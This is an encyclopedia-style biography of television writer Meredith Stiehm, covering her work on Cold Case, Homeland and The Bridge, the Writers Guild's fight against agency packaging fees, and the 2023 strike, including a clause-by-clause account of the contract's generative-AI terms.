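# Meredith Stiehm: television writer and president of the Writers Guild of America West

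## Television career, from NYPD Blue to Homeland

Meredith Stiehm is an American television writer and producer who created the CBS police drama *Cold Case* and wrote for *NYPD Blue*, *ER* and *Homeland*. From 2021 to 2025 she was president of the Writers Guild of America West, the Los Angeles-based union of film and television writers. She joined the Guild in 1994 and, according to its short biography *Meredith Stiehm*, sat on its board for six years before becoming president.

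### How American television organises and pays its writers

A drama series usually has a writers' room, a group of writers who plan the season together and then divide up the scripts. The showrunner, the writer-producer in charge of the series, hires the writers, approves the stories and revises the drafts. Newcomers start as staff writers. Those who stay move up through titles such as story editor, producer, co-executive producer and executive producer, so many of the "producers" in a drama's credits are senior writers.

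Writers in the room earn a fee by the week or by the episode. Whoever gets the credit for a script earns a separate fee for it and, later, residuals, which are payments for reuse such as reruns. The Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), which usually runs for three years, sets minimum pay, credits and working terms. The Guild and its sister union, the Writers Guild of America East, negotiate it with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming companies. A writer with a good agent can get more than the minimum pay.

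Much of a television writer's pay comes by the episode, so income depends heavily on the length of a season. A broadcast network such as CBS typically ordered 22 episodes a year. Streaming services order far fewer. The Los Angeles Times' *Are writers getting left behind by the streaming revolution?* reported in August 2021 that their writers often work in "mini rooms", small groups that might keep a writer committed for a year on pay for as few as six episodes. At the same fee per episode, that is a little over a quarter of the pay for 22. Stiehm told the newspaper that scripts for Netflix also still paid less than scripts for CBS. She made her name under the older broadcast system, and the streaming system became a cause of the 2023 strike.

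### First scripts, NYPD Blue and ER

Stiehm studied English and playwriting at the University of Pennsylvania, graduated in 1990 and got her first job in Los Angeles as a production assistant on the film *Batman Returns*. According to Apple TV's *Meredith Stiehm*, her writing career began in 1994 with "The Letter", a script she submitted to *Northern Exposure*, a comedy-drama about a doctor in small-town Alaska. She then spent two years on the teenage soap *Beverly Hills, 90210*. In 1996 she moved to *NYPD Blue*, ABC's drama about a squad of New York detectives, and stayed for four years.

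Her work on *NYPD Blue* brought Stiehm her only Emmy nomination for writing, in 1998. She shared it with Bill Clark, David Milch and Ted Mann for the episode "Lost Israel", according to Infoplease's *50th Emmy Awards*. "Lost Israel — Part II", written by Clark, Milch and Nicholas Wootton, was nominated for the same award. Apple TV's profile mistakenly lists Stiehm as a winner that year. The Television Academy, which awards the Emmys, lists her as a nominee. Its page for Clark shows one win and one losing nomination for drama writing in 1998. Those two scripts were his only nominees, so Part II must have won.

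The Television Academy lists Stiehm as a producer in *NYPD Blue*'s 1999 nomination for best drama series. After working on the CBS police drama *The District*, she moved to NBC's hospital series *ER*, where she was a co-executive producer by 2001.

### Cold Case

Crime dramas suited Stiehm better than medical ones. She told the Philadelphia Inquirer in April 2003 that a hospital drama has no villain and no pursuit of justice: "Terrible things happen, but you can't hunt down who did it." By then she was writing a pilot for CBS and the producer Jerry Bruckheimer, whose *CSI* was already a hit on the network. The pilot's working title was "Cold Cases" until that proved too close to *Cold Case Files*, a documentary series on A&E.

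The idea for *Cold Case* came partly from *NYPD Blue*. Stiehm had loved writing about detectives, but they were men, and she wanted a woman in the lead. She could think of one strong precedent, Helen Mirren's Jane Tennison in the British series *Prime Suspect*. Stiehm's own detective, Lilly Rush, is guarded and absorbed in her work. Rush knows she cannot be tougher than the men around her, so she has to out-think people. Kathryn Morris, who played Rush, later spoke of parents whose daughters now wanted to be detectives, and said in Start TV's *Kathryn Morris' Cold Case role paved the way for others* that this had been Stiehm's aim.

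Stiehm wanted to set the show in an East Coast city. She considered Baltimore, but *Homicide: Life on the Street* had already used it, so she chose Philadelphia, the city she knew best after Los Angeles. The summer before the pilot, she spent time there with a lieutenant and a detective from the police department's homicide division. A police spokesman told the Inquirer that no woman had ever supervised Philadelphia's cold-case unit, so Rush had no real-life counterpart as head of the squad. The producers of *Cold Squad*, a Canadian series that had started five years earlier, claimed that CBS's show copied theirs and had lawyers looking into it in November 2003.

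An episode of *Cold Case* opens in the year of the crime, which in the pilot is 1976. The story then jumps to the present, where a new witness or new evidence gives the squad a reason to reopen the file. The detectives interview people who knew the victim, and each interview turns into a flashback of what the witness remembers. Two actors usually play each witness, one in the past and one in the present, and scenes switch between them. Songs from the period play during the flashbacks. The confession comes near the end, with a last flashback that shows the killing. Some cases are only a year or two old, and others go back to the 1910s.

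Stiehm thought old cases worked much better for *Cold Case*. In August 2004, before the second season, she explained why to Dave Mason in *'Cold Case' returns after first-season success*. She said that real cold-case squads date from the 1990s, exist because of DNA, and solve most of their cases from old blood or semen. A laboratory result makes for a thin story, so she preferred cases where the detectives had to go back to people who once kept quiet and find a way to make them talk. Those stories need enough time to have passed for a witness to have changed.

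The episode Stiehm held up as the one to emulate was "A Time to Hate", the seventh broadcast, written by Jan Oxenberg. It concerns a man's murder in the 1960s in what a later generation would call a gay-bashing. Stiehm said nobody could have told that story at the time because people did not yet have the term.

It is normal for someone other than the showrunner to write the model episode. Stiehm wrote or co-wrote ten of the 156 episodes, four of them in the first season, including the pilot, "Look Again", and the season finale, "Lover's Lane". Her only script credit after the fourth season is for "Two Weddings" in 2010. The series reflects her design much more than her dialogue.

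The pilot of *Cold Case* drew nearly 16 million viewers on 28 September 2003. Average viewership was highest in the second season, at about 15 million an episode, and one episode in November 2005 reached 19.4 million. The writers' strike of 2007–08 cut the fifth season to 18 episodes. By the seventh season the average had fallen below 10 million, and CBS cancelled the series on 18 May 2010, about two weeks after a finale that left several characters in danger. The period songs were expensive to license, which kept the show off DVD, and no service streamed the complete run until the Roku Channel did in 2020. Years after the deal, Stiehm learned how much her own talent agency had been making from the show, and the discovery helped draw her into union politics.

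### Homeland and The Bridge

Stiehm was one of the original writers of *Homeland*, which began on the subscription channel Showtime in October 2011 and ran in 12-episode seasons. Howard Gordon and Alex Gansa adapted it from an Israeli series, *Prisoners of War*. Its heroine, Carrie Mathison, is a CIA officer who suspects that Nicholas Brody, an American marine just home from years of captivity, now works for the enemy. Stiehm wrote "The Weekend", in which Carrie and Brody go to a cabin and Brody learns of her suspicion. With Chip Johannessen she wrote "The Vest", in which Carrie has a manic episode while Brody prepares an attack. In the second season she wrote "New Car Smell" and "The Clearing" alone and the finale, "The Choice", with Gansa.

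Stiehm's next series was *The Bridge*, an American version of *Bron/Broen* for the cable channel FX. The original starts with a body lying exactly across the border on the bridge between Denmark and Sweden, so a detective from each country has to take the case. Stiehm was working full-time on *Homeland* and did not feel able to take on the series alone, so she shared it with Elwood Reid, a novelist who had written for the last two seasons of *Cold Case*.

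Shine America, the company producing the remake, wanted to set it on the bridge between Detroit and Windsor, Ontario. Stiehm liked the location, which was a natural match for the original's cold, wintry setting. But Reid kept pressing for Mexico, and the two of them persuaded Shine to make the change rather late, she said in July 2013 in Uproxx's *‘The Bridge’ producer Meredith Stiehm on translating Denmark/Sweden into U.S./Mexico*. Reid gave Assignment X a similar account, saying he kept suggesting Mexico while others resisted. They had the support of John Landgraf, the head of FX, who according to TV Guide had been trying for years to place a show on the U.S.-Mexico border.

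American viewers would barely notice the differences between Danes and Swedes, but moving the story to El Paso and Ciudad Juárez gave the writers two languages, a drug war and two very unequal police forces. The American detective, Sonya Cross, has Asperger's syndrome and follows the rules, while her Mexican partner, Marco Ruiz, knows that rules count for little in Juárez. The new setting also required knowledge the writers lacked. Reid, who described himself to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) as an "average white guy from Cleveland", spoke little Spanish. He and Stiehm wrote the first few episodes in English, then brought in a Spanish-speaking director, Gerardo Naranjo, and actors from Mexico. The series aired in both languages, with subtitles, and won a Peabody Award, a broadcasting prize.

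Stiehm stopped running *The Bridge* after one season. On 20 November 2013, TV Guide's *The Bridge Boss Meredith Stiehm Returning to Homeland as Executive Producer* reported that she had made a deal with Fox 21, the studio behind *Homeland*, to work on its fourth season and a likely fifth, and to develop new projects. The public explanation for her departure comes from a single story in The Hollywood Reporter. Citing that story, the entertainment site mxdwn wrote that she and Reid did not always "see eye to eye" on how to run the show, and ScreenCrush wrote of apparent creative differences over the second season. Stiehm remained an executive producer of *The Bridge* and was writing the second season's opening episode with Reid, according to TheWrap's *‘The Bridge’ EP Meredith Stiehm Returning to ‘Homeland’*. FX cancelled the series in October 2014, after 26 episodes.

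By the time the news came out, Stiehm had co-written the finale of *Homeland*'s third season, "The Star", with Gansa. She then wrote "About a Boy" and "Long Time Coming" for the fourth season and co-wrote "Super Powers" and "New Normal" for the fifth. This brought her total to ten *Homeland* scripts, the same number she wrote for *Cold Case*, though over less than half as many episodes. She has also written pilots for HBO, Showtime, Amazon and BBC America.

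### Emmy nominations

Most of the honours listed in Stiehm's biographies went to a series, and she shared them with its other producers or writers. The Television Academy's *Meredith Stiehm* lists six Emmy nominations and one win. Only the first nomination was for a script, "Lost Israel".

| Year | Series | Category | Stiehm's role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | *NYPD Blue* | Writing for a drama series | Co-writer | Nominated |
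| 1999 | *NYPD Blue* | Drama series | Producer | Nominated |
| 2001 | *ER* | Drama series | Co-executive producer | Nominated |
| 2012 | *Homeland* | Drama series | Consulting producer | Won |
| 2015 | *Homeland* | Drama series | Executive producer | Nominated |
| 2016 | *Homeland* | Drama series | Executive producer | Nominated |

Eleven people received the 2012 award, and Post Magazine listed them with their titles. The Guild's biography credits her with two series nominations for *ER*, but the Academy lists only one, and its figure is more reliable. The Golden Globe, Writers Guild and Peabody awards in the Guild's biography were for *Homeland* as a series.

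### Women in the writers' room

"'NYPD Blue' was all white men and me," Stiehm told the Los Angeles Times in 2021, and she said the same of *Homeland*, "all the way through". The surviving credits mostly support her claim that there were no other women. The other ten producers named in *NYPD Blue*'s 1999 nomination were men, and she was the only woman with a writing credit in the first two seasons of *Homeland*. But "all the way through" is a slight overstatement, because Barbara Hall and Charlotte Stoudt wrote for the third season, and Stoudt co-wrote "New Normal" with Stiehm.

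In 2004, five women were running series at CBS, and Stiehm, at 35, was the youngest. Even so, on the first day of shooting *Cold Case*, somebody mistook her for the lead actress's stand-in.

Stiehm told the *Los Angeles Times* that in three turns as a showrunner she had always had "gender equity" on her staff and had always hired people of colour. The first season of *Cold Case* fits her claim about gender, as women wrote or co-wrote 17 of its 23 episodes, including four by Stiehm. In the last season women wrote or co-wrote six of 22, though by then Stiehm was writing very little for the show, and script credits are only a rough guide to who was on the writing staff.

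She complained that all this depended on her. She said that no studio had ever stopped her from hiring that way, but "nobody makes me do it either", and that no executive had looked at a room of white men and called it a problem. She was taking part in a Guild programme to teach showrunners about diverse hiring, but she thought the studios also had a key role, since they pick the writer-producers who do the hiring. She also noted the lack of writers with disabilities.

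## The dispute over agents' fees and the 2021 election

Before she became president, Stiehm helped lead the Guild's campaign against packaging fees, the payments that talent agencies took from studios in place of commission from their clients. The campaign began in 2018 and ended the fees on new shows. *Cold Case* was one of the examples the Guild cited most.

### How a packaging fee worked

An agent finds a writer work and negotiates the pay, traditionally for 10% of what the client earns, so the agent earns more when the client does. On a packaged show, the studio paid the agency directly instead, and the agency charged its clients no commission. A package might combine a writer, a director and a star from one agency's list. But an agency could get the same fee for supplying a single person to create and run the show, as Reilly (2019) explained in *Inside the Writer-Agent Drama That Could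 Rock Hollywood This Weekend*.

The usual formula was "3-3-10". The agency received 3% of the licence fee, the price a network pays the studio for each episode, up front from the production budget. The studio owed the agency another 3% if the series reached net profit. The agency also received 10% of the show's profits, under a looser definition of profit, for as long as the show earned any. The Writers Guild of America's *No Conflict, No Interest* (2019) put the up-front payment at about $30,000 to $75,000 an episode and estimated that almost 90% of scripted series in the 2016–17 season were packages.

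If the licence fee is $2.5 million an episode, the up-front payment is $75,000, the amount the Guild said *Cold Case* paid. The table compares this payment with the commission from a writer who also earns $75,000 an episode.

| | Per episode | 22-episode season |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's pay | $75,000 | $1,650,000 |
| 10% commission on that pay | $7,500 | $165,000 |
| Up-front packaging fee | $75,000 | $1,650,000 |
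| Deferred fee, if the show reaches net profit | $75,000 | $1,650,000 |

The up-front fee alone was ten times the commission, but the real gap was smaller because the agency gave up commission from all its clients on the show, including any actors and directors. Those clients would have to earn a combined $750,000 an episode for their commissions to match the fee. On a show with expensive stars and no profits, an agency could earn less from packaging than from commissions.

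The Guild's main objection was that the packaging fee gave agents interests that conflicted with their clients'. An agency gained nothing directly from a client's raise, and the raise reduced the agency's share of the profits by adding to costs. The agency had a reason to sell a show to whichever studio offered the biggest fee, and to keep its writers off projects with other agencies' clients, since the agencies would have to split the fee. The Writers Guild of America's *Complaint* (2019) describes an agency offering a studio a writer for $14,000 an episode when he had previously earned $20,000. The fee also used money in the budget that could have gone to salaries. Even a fee of $25,000 an episode would have paid for roughly one more senior writer or two junior ones.

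The Guild had weaker evidence that packaging had driven down writers' pay in general. It pointed to a 23% fall in the median weekly earnings of television writer-producers between 2014 and 2016. But packaging was decades old by then, and in 2021 Stiehm herself blamed short streaming seasons for reducing writers' incomes.

### What Stiehm said about Cold Case, and CAA's reply

Stiehm was 32 when she created *Cold Case*, and she told the Los Angeles Times that she had not known what packaging meant. Her agency was Creative Artists Agency (CAA), one of the four largest. According to *Hollywood Writers Sue Talent Agencies In Escalating Battle Over Packaging Fees* (Shaw, 2019), she found out about its packaging fee while working on the budget for the seventh season. CBS wanted $500,000 in cuts, so she spent less on music, which she thought hurt the show. When she learned that CAA was getting $75,000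 an episode, she asked the studio, Warner Bros., whether the agency would take less, and was told the number was fixed. Over 22 episodes the fee came to $1.65 million, more than three times the cut CBS wanted.

Stiehm's accounts of how long she took to find out differ slightly. In the Writers Guild of America East's *Writers Guild of America Announces Lawsuit* (2019), she said it took "six years and 134 episodes", which fits the budget story because the first six seasons had 134 episodes. In 2021 she told the Los Angeles Times it took eight years.

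Stiehm said CAA ended up making 94 cents for every dollar she earned from the show. A normal commission would have been 10 cents. Shaw described the 94-cent figure as Stiehm's estimate. It is broadly consistent with the Guild's allegations in the complaint that the $75,000 exceeded Stiehm's own pay per episode for at least the first two years, and that by 2019 CAA was receiving almost exactly as much of the show's profits as she was.

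CAA told the Los Angeles Times that Stiehm's agent had told her about the packaging process and fees. In a court filing, it denied her claims against the agency and called them "preposterous". The two sides settled before trial, so neither account was tested in court. Even if CAA was right, the Guild would still have had its argument that a client could consent to the conflict of interest only after seeing the specific terms of the packaging agreement, and that virtually no writer had ever seen one.

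### The agencies' case for packaging

A writer whose own agency packaged the show kept the 10% they would otherwise have paid in commission. The agencies argued that if packaging ended, studios would keep the savings and writers would have to pay commission. In March 2019 their trade body, the Association of Talent Agents, estimated that writers would have owed $49 million in commissions in the 2017–18 season without packaging. It put the total for writers, actors, directors and producers at $111 million a year, Screen Daily reported. The association proposed letting clients choose between packaging and commission.

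United Talent Agency (UTA), another of the big four, also had a study, which found that writers earned 16% more in salary on packaged shows. The comparison left out profit shares and is hard to interpret because so few shows were unpackaged. The agencies may simply have packaged the shows that had more money.

In *But, I Like Not Paying 10% Commission*, the Writers Guild of America West conceded to members that ending packaging would cost some of them money at first, and that there was no guarantee the studios' savings would reach writers. But it expected agents who worked on commission to win back more than the 10% over time. It also said that a creator with a profitable show was probably already losing out, because the agency took its share of the profits first.

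It could also be argued that packaging created work. Miceli (2020), in *Packaging Deals in the Entertainment Industry*, examined this argument with a simple bargaining model in which somebody must spend money putting a project together before anyone can divide the proceeds. The project needs two people, such as a writer and an actor. They bargain with the studio over the surplus, which is the project's revenue minus what the two could have earned elsewhere.

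If the studio puts the project together, it bargains with the writer and the actor separately, and each of the three gets a third of the surplus. If an agency puts it together, the agency bargains for both clients together, and the studio gets half the surplus while the agency and its clients get the other half. Suppose the surplus is $12 million and assembling the project costs $3 million. Under the studio system, the writer and actor get $8 million between them, before commission. Under packaging, the agency and its clients get $6 million between them and have to pay the $3 million cost. If assembly costs $5 million instead, a studio expecting a $4 million share will not start the project, but an agency and its clients would still net $1 million, so the show would get made.

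In this model, packaging therefore gives talent less money per show but leads to more shows. Miceli concluded that the effect on their total income was ambiguous. He also found that commission may better align agents' interests with their clients', as the Guild said. His argument for packaging depends on the agency assembling the package and bearing the cost, which is hard to reconcile with a full fee for supplying one showrunner. Stiehm believed that agencies made deals at the start of a show and did nothing afterwards.

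### The campaign and the settlement

In April 2018 the Guild gave the agents' association a year's notice that it was ending their 1976 agreement. The Guild wanted a new code of conduct that banned packaging fees and agency ownership of production companies. CAA, UTA and William Morris Endeavor (WME) had all moved into production, so a writer's agency could also be the writer's employer.

David Goodman was president of the Guild during the dispute. Stiehm was on the board and co-chaired the committee negotiating with the agencies, at first with Chris Keyser, a former president, and later also with David Shore. In March 2019 members approved the code by 7,882 votes to 392. The agencies then offered to share part of their packaging fees with writers, but the talks failed. On 12 April the Guild announced that agents had to sign the code to represent its members.

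Over 7,000 writers fired their agents that month, according to Follows. The Guild had ordered them to, since its working rules let members use only agencies it had approved. Stiehm left WME, which had represented her since about 2011. Some members thought the Guild was handling the dispute badly. Fortune (2019) reported that about 500 of them, calling themselves Writers for Negotiation, set up a private online forum to discuss it.

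On 17 April the Guild and eight writers, including Stiehm and David Simon, the creator of *The Wire*, sued the four largest agencies in a Los Angeles court. They argued that packaging broke the agents' legal duty of loyalty to their clients, and that the fees were illegal kickbacks because federal labour law forbids an employer to pay its employees' representatives. The agencies responded in June with federal antitrust suits, accusing the Guild of organising an unlawful boycott. Competition Policy International (2019) reported that the Guild withdrew its case in August and brought its claims in federal court instead. Stiehm was the only individual writer with claims against WME and one of six with claims against CAA.

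Neither side got the other's case thrown out. The judge refused to dismiss the agencies' antitrust claims, according to the law firm Shearman & Sterling. In 2020 he dismissed several of the Guild's claims, including racketeering and federal price-fixing, but allowed a price-fixing claim under California law. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *"Packaging Fees" Dispute* (2020), he also let the writers pursue their claims that the agencies had broken their duty of loyalty and competed unfairly. The ruling did not settle whether CAA had told Stiehm about the fee, because at that stage the writers only had to allege facts that could support a case.

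The four big agencies settled one at a time, UTA and ICM Partners before CAA and WME. In September 2020 CAA announced that it had signed an agreement, but Stiehm and her co-chairs wrote to members that it had not, because it was still asking for changes. In November CAA and WME asked the court to stop the boycott. CAA said it had already met the Guild's demands and that the Guild was "refusing to take 'yes' for an answer", according to JD Supra. CAA was also losing business, with 18 of its former writer clients by then at UTA and 16 at other agencies. The Guild replied that it needed to understand the two agencies' ownership structures before it could know whether a deal would end their conflicts of interest. CAA then settled, and WME followed early in 2021.

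The Guild got nearly everything it wanted on packaging. Agencies could not negotiate new packaging fees from 1 July 2022, and their commission could not exceed 10%, according to Writers Guild of America West's *Franchised Agency FAQ*. The ban did not cover shows that already had a package, such as *Cold Case*. The Guild compromised on production, letting agencies keep stakes of up to 20% in production companies. The agencies also agreed to give the Guild information about writers' contracts. Both sides dropped their suits, so no court ruled on whether packaging was legal.

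### From the board to the presidency

Stiehm had served six years on the board and worked on two rounds of talks with the studios before she ran for president. She was on the negotiating committee in 2017, when the two sides reached a deal just in time to avoid a strike. In 2020 streaming pay might have led to a strike, but the pandemic had already shut down production, so the writers had little leverage. They still won paid parental leave and higher residuals for streaming shows. "I'm actually surprised how well we did," Stiehm told the Los Angeles Times.

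Nobody ran against Stiehm in 2021. The Guild's rules call for more than one candidate for each officer's post, but its nominating committee could not find anyone else willing to stand for president, vice-president or secretary-treasurer, according to Writers Guild of America West (2021). Other members could still have entered with 25 signatures. Voting closed on 21 September, and Stiehm received 2,674 votes from 2,975 valid ballots, or about 90%, according to Writers Guild of America West's *WGAW Announces 2021 Officers and Board of Directors Election Results* (2021). Roughly three in ten members voted. Her running mates, Michele Mulroney and Betsy Thomas, were also unopposed, and each got slightly more votes than she did.

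Stiehm had told the Los Angeles Times in her August interview that her priority in the next contract talks, due in 2023, was streaming pay. She wanted to end the discount on streaming scripts, which the Guild had accepted when the business was new, but she did not think higher residuals would be enough. Short seasons had changed the job, and the companies that made the shows now often owned the services that showed them, so writers needed a new way of getting paid.

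Stiehm planned to spend the next year and a half finding out what members wanted and working out a strategy. The contracts that agencies now shared would help the Guild spot unpaid money and prepare for the talks. She compared the moment to 2007, when writers went on strike for 100 days over pay for work shown online, and she expected another fight. She had learned from the campaign against the agencies "how effective we can be".

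AI did not come up in the interview or in Stiehm's victory statement. OpenAI released ChatGPT 14 months after the election.

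## The 2023 strike and its contract terms on AI

Stiehm forecast a fight over streaming pay in 2021, and it came when the writers' contract expired on 1 May 2023. The next day, the Guild and its sister union in the East, known together as the WGA, called about 11,500 writers out on a strike that lasted 148 days. Streaming was the main cause. AI was a newer concern, and lawyers were still working on the wording of the AI terms the day before the two sides announced a deal.

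### The demands and the studios' answer

On 17 April the Guilds announced that members had authorised a strike by 9,020 votes to 198. WGA's *Strike Authorization Vote Results* (2023) described the 79% turnout and 98% majority as records. The table compares the main demands with the AMPTP's offer on 1 May and the eventual deal, based on the comparison that WGA (2023) published when the strike ended.

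| | Guild's demand | AMPTP's offer, 1 May | Deal, 24 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rises in most minimum pay | 6%, 5%, 5% | 4%, 3%, 2% | 5%, 4%, 3.5% |
| Minimum staff for a 10-episode season | 8 writers | None | 5 writers |
| Extra pay for popular streaming shows | A residual based on viewing | None | A bonus for the most-watched shows |
| AI | No AI scripts or source material, no training on writers' work | Annual meetings about technology | AI text does not count as literary or source material; training unresolved |
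| Guild's estimate of yearly value | $429 million | $86 million | $233 million |

The Guild asked for minimum pay to rise by a compounded 16.9% over three years. The studios offered 9.3%, and the two sides agreed on 13%.

The two sides disagreed about what the studios' offer was worth. The Guild valued the rise in minimum pay at about $41 million a year. In AMPTP's *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023), published two days into the strike, the studios used data from the writers' pension and health plans to value it at $97 million, not counting their other increases. They also rejected the Guild's claim that television writing was turning into gig work. By their figures, a staff writer on a typical streaming series worked 20 to 24 weeks and earned at least $91,000, with health and pension benefits.

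The studios objected strongly to minimum staffing, which the Guild wanted as a remedy for mini rooms. They called it a "hiring quota" that would make them employ writers whether or not a show needed them. They argued that a single rule would not suit every series, because some have one writer and others a small team. This was a reasonable objection to the original demand, and the final contract exempts any season written by one person. Other seasons need at least three writers for up to six episodes, five for seven to 12, and six for 13 or more, whereas the Guild's demand would have required 12 writers for a 22-episode network season. Three of the writers must be writer-producers, so a studio can staff a six-episode season without hiring anyone junior.

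The streaming bonus goes to writers of a series or film whose views in its first 90 days equal at least 20% of the service's domestic subscribers. Views are the hours streamed divided by the running time. In an example from the WGA's *2023 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, subscribers watch 180 million hours of an eight-hour Netflix season, which makes 22.5 million views. Netflix had about 75 million domestic subscribers, so the season passes the threshold of 15 million views, and each one-hour episode written under the new contract earns a bonus of $16,415.

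In May, the Guild demanded that AI not write or rewrite literary material, that studios not use AI text as source material, and that nobody train AI on scripts covered by the contract. The AMPTP rejected all three demands and offered a yearly meeting to discuss advances in technology. It said the subject needed much more discussion, and that the existing contract defined a writer as a person, so AI could not receive a writing credit.

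That did not address the Guild's worry about pay, because a studio could save money with an AI program without crediting it. The studio could generate a script, hand it to a writer and call the job a rewrite, which has a much lower minimum fee than a new screenplay. If the AI script also counted as source material, the writer could lose part of the credit.

### Stiehm's letters to shareholders

On 30 May Stiehm wrote to shareholders of Netflix and Comcast, which owns NBCUniversal, urging them to vote against the companies' executive pay. TheWrap published both letters. She wrote that Netflix had paid its top executives $166 million in 2022, while the writers' demands would cost it an estimated $68 million a year. For Comcast the figures were $130 million and $34 million. She also argued that the strike was a risk to investors. It had held up dozens of Netflix projects just as the company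 was introducing advertising and cracking down on password sharing.

Fortune (2023) reported that Netflix's shareholders withheld support for the pay packages that week. The letter may have helped, but Stiehm had written that investors "have long taken issue with Netflix's executive pay". Such votes are nonbinding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WGA blasts studio executive pay in message to Comcast, Netflix shareholders* (2023), so this one put no direct pressure on Netflix to settle.

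### From stalemate to a deal

The AMPTP made the writers no new offer for the first 102 days of the strike. It reached a deal with the Directors Guild in early June, but SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, went on strike in mid-July. Ellen Stutzman, the Guild's chief negotiator, told Deadline in September that the studios had planned to settle with the other unions and then tell writers to accept the same terms. The 11 August offer gives her account some support, because its terms on minimum pay and streaming residuals came from the directors' deal, according to WGA's *Negotiations Update 8-24-23* (2023).

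The studios did move significantly on AI in August. The Guild explained its revised AI proposal on 16 August, and the studios replied the next day with a new version. They said it guaranteed that AI would not affect writers' pay, credit or separated rights (the rights a writer keeps after selling an original script). AMPTP (2023) described the two sides as close on AI and complained that the Guild had not identified any remaining gaps in the offer. But the dispute was by then mostly about training, and the Guild had told its members on 24 August that the studios still refused to regulate the use of writers' work to train AI.

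The talks as a whole were going badly. On 22 August four chief executives met the Guild's negotiators and urged them to accept the offer of 11 August. When the negotiators refused, the AMPTP published a summary of the offer that night, which angered many writers. For weeks afterward, each side insisted that the other should make the next proposal.

Chris Keyser, who co-chaired the negotiating committee with David A. Goodman, got the talks moving again. He spoke to Disney's Bob Iger for more than an hour on 10 September and called David Zaslav of Warner Bros. Discovery three nights later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *False starts, secret talks*. They agreed to stop arguing about whose turn it was. Iger, Zaslav, Donna Langley of NBCUniversal and Ted Sarandos of Netflix joined the talks on 20 September and brought a full counterproposal that included the streaming bonus.

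The talks nearly stalled on the second day, when the executives walked out over what they saw as new demands. Insiders told TheWrap, in *5 Days to End the Strike*, that the dispute was about protecting writers who refused to cross the actors' picket lines. Michele Mulroney, the Guild's vice-president, said the Guild had raised nothing new. Stutzman settled the matter with Carol Lombardini, the AMPTP's president, and talks continued. The two sides had resolved the main issues by 23 September, leaving the lawyers to finish the contract language, and announced the deal the next evening.

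Stutzman had become chief negotiator only after David Young, who had long held the job, went on medical leave (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Stutzman led the bargaining, and Keyser made the calls that restarted it. Stiehm took part in the talks, wrote to shareholders and spoke publicly for the Guild, including on AI in the Senate that September. TheWrap's day-by-day account of the final talks does not mention Stiehm, and none of the other accounts credits her with a particular contract term.

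Stiehm won a second term on 19 September, the day before the decisive talks began. She received 3,354 votes to 300 for Rich Talarico, a comedy writer who had campaigned for more open studio accounting. TheWrap's *Meredith Stiehm Easily Reelected as WGA West President* (2023) reported her share as 91%, while the Los Angeles Times' *WGA West President Meredith Stiehm easily reelected amid long writers' strike* gave 89%, which is her share of all 3,783 valid ballots, including some with no vote for president. Members had a strong reason to show unity during the strike, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought of her first term.

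### Article 72, clause by clause

The AI terms form a new Article 72 of the Minimum Basic Agreement. WGA (2023) published the full text, which has seven clauses.

- **A. Definition.** Generative AI learns patterns from data and produces content, including written material. ChatGPT is one of the examples. The definition excludes "traditional AI", such as the software behind visual effects.
- **B. AI is not a writer.** Neither kind of AI is a person, so neither can be a writer, and nothing either one writes counts as literary material.
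- **C. AI text cannot reduce a writer's pay or credit.** If a company gives a writer unpublished AI text as the basis for a script, it must disclose where the text came from. The text does not count as assigned material, which affects pay, or as source material, which affects credit. It cannot cost the writer separated rights.
- **D. Writers need consent.** A writer must get the company's permission before using generative AI and must follow its policies. The company can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright.
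- **E. Companies cannot require AI writing.** A company cannot make a writer use a program such as ChatGPT to write as a condition of employment. It can require software that does not generate text, such as a plagiarism checker.
- **F. Both sides reserve their rights.** The law is unsettled, and the parties keep whatever legal claims they have. The Guild or a writer can still argue that training AI on a script infringes rights the writer has kept.
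- **G. Regular meetings.** Each company must meet the Guild at least twice a year, if the Guild asks, to discuss how it uses generative AI and plans to use it.

Clause G keeps the studios' original offer but provides for two meetings a year instead of one. The Guild got most of what it wanted on pay and credit in clauses B and C, but not the ban on AI training.

Clause C also covers writers who choose to use AI. If the company consents, the finished script counts as the writer's own literary material. WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence* tells members that a company must disclose any material that incorporates AI text. But the contract requires disclosure of material "produced by" AI, which does not describe a script that a writer prepared with permitted help from AI. A second writer hired to revise such a script might therefore have no clear right to know that AI was used.

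### What the first writer of an AI script is paid

Suppose a studio uses AI to generate a screenplay for a film costing at least $5 million, then asks a writer to rewrite it and supplies no other material. The table compares the minimum fee for an ordinary rewrite with the minimum under Article 72. The figures are the WGA's published 2022–23 rates plus the 5% rise in the new contract.

| | Ordinary rewrite | Rewrite of an AI screenplay |
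|---|---|---|
| Basic fee | $42,653 | $95,951 |
| Supplement for working without assigned material | None | $21,328 |
| Minimum total | $42,653 | $117,279 |

The writer receives the full screenplay fee because, under the contract, no earlier screenplay exists. For the same reason, the studio owes the supplement, which is due when a studio hires a writer at the minimum without providing a novel, play, story or treatment to work from. Together the two payments total 2.75 times the rewrite fee.

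A writer starting from a blank page would also get $117,279, so the AI draft doesn't reduce the minimum fee the studio owes. The writer working from the AI draft also counts as the first writer for credit and can still qualify for separated rights. If the studio then hires a second person to revise the script, that job is an ordinary rewrite with a minimum of $42,653.

The rule is similar in television. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated story and asks for a script based on it, the writer must get at least the minimum pay for both story and script.

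### What the contract left open

Studios may still use generative AI, including to write. WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA* states that "AI can't write or rewrite literary material", but "literary material" is a contract term for work by human writers. Article 72 excludes AI text from that category without limiting how many outlines and drafts a studio can generate. The protections in clause C apply once the studio gives one of these to a writer as the basis for a script.

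Article 72 also does not require a studio to hire a writer. The staffing minimums do that for most series, but films have no equivalent. Copyright gives studios another reason to want a human writer, since the AMPTP said in May that AI material could not be copyrighted, but the Guild does not control copyright law. The worked example also concerns minimum pay, so a studio could still argue that a writer who normally earns far more than the minimum should take a lower fee because an AI draft had made the job easier.

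AI training remained the largest gap in the contract. Clause F leaves writers free to object but does not stop a studio from training AI on scripts or licensing them to an AI company. Studios usually own the copyright in scripts they commission, so a writer's objection would have to rest on rights the writer had kept. The 2026 contract added a duty to notify the Guild of some licensing deals.

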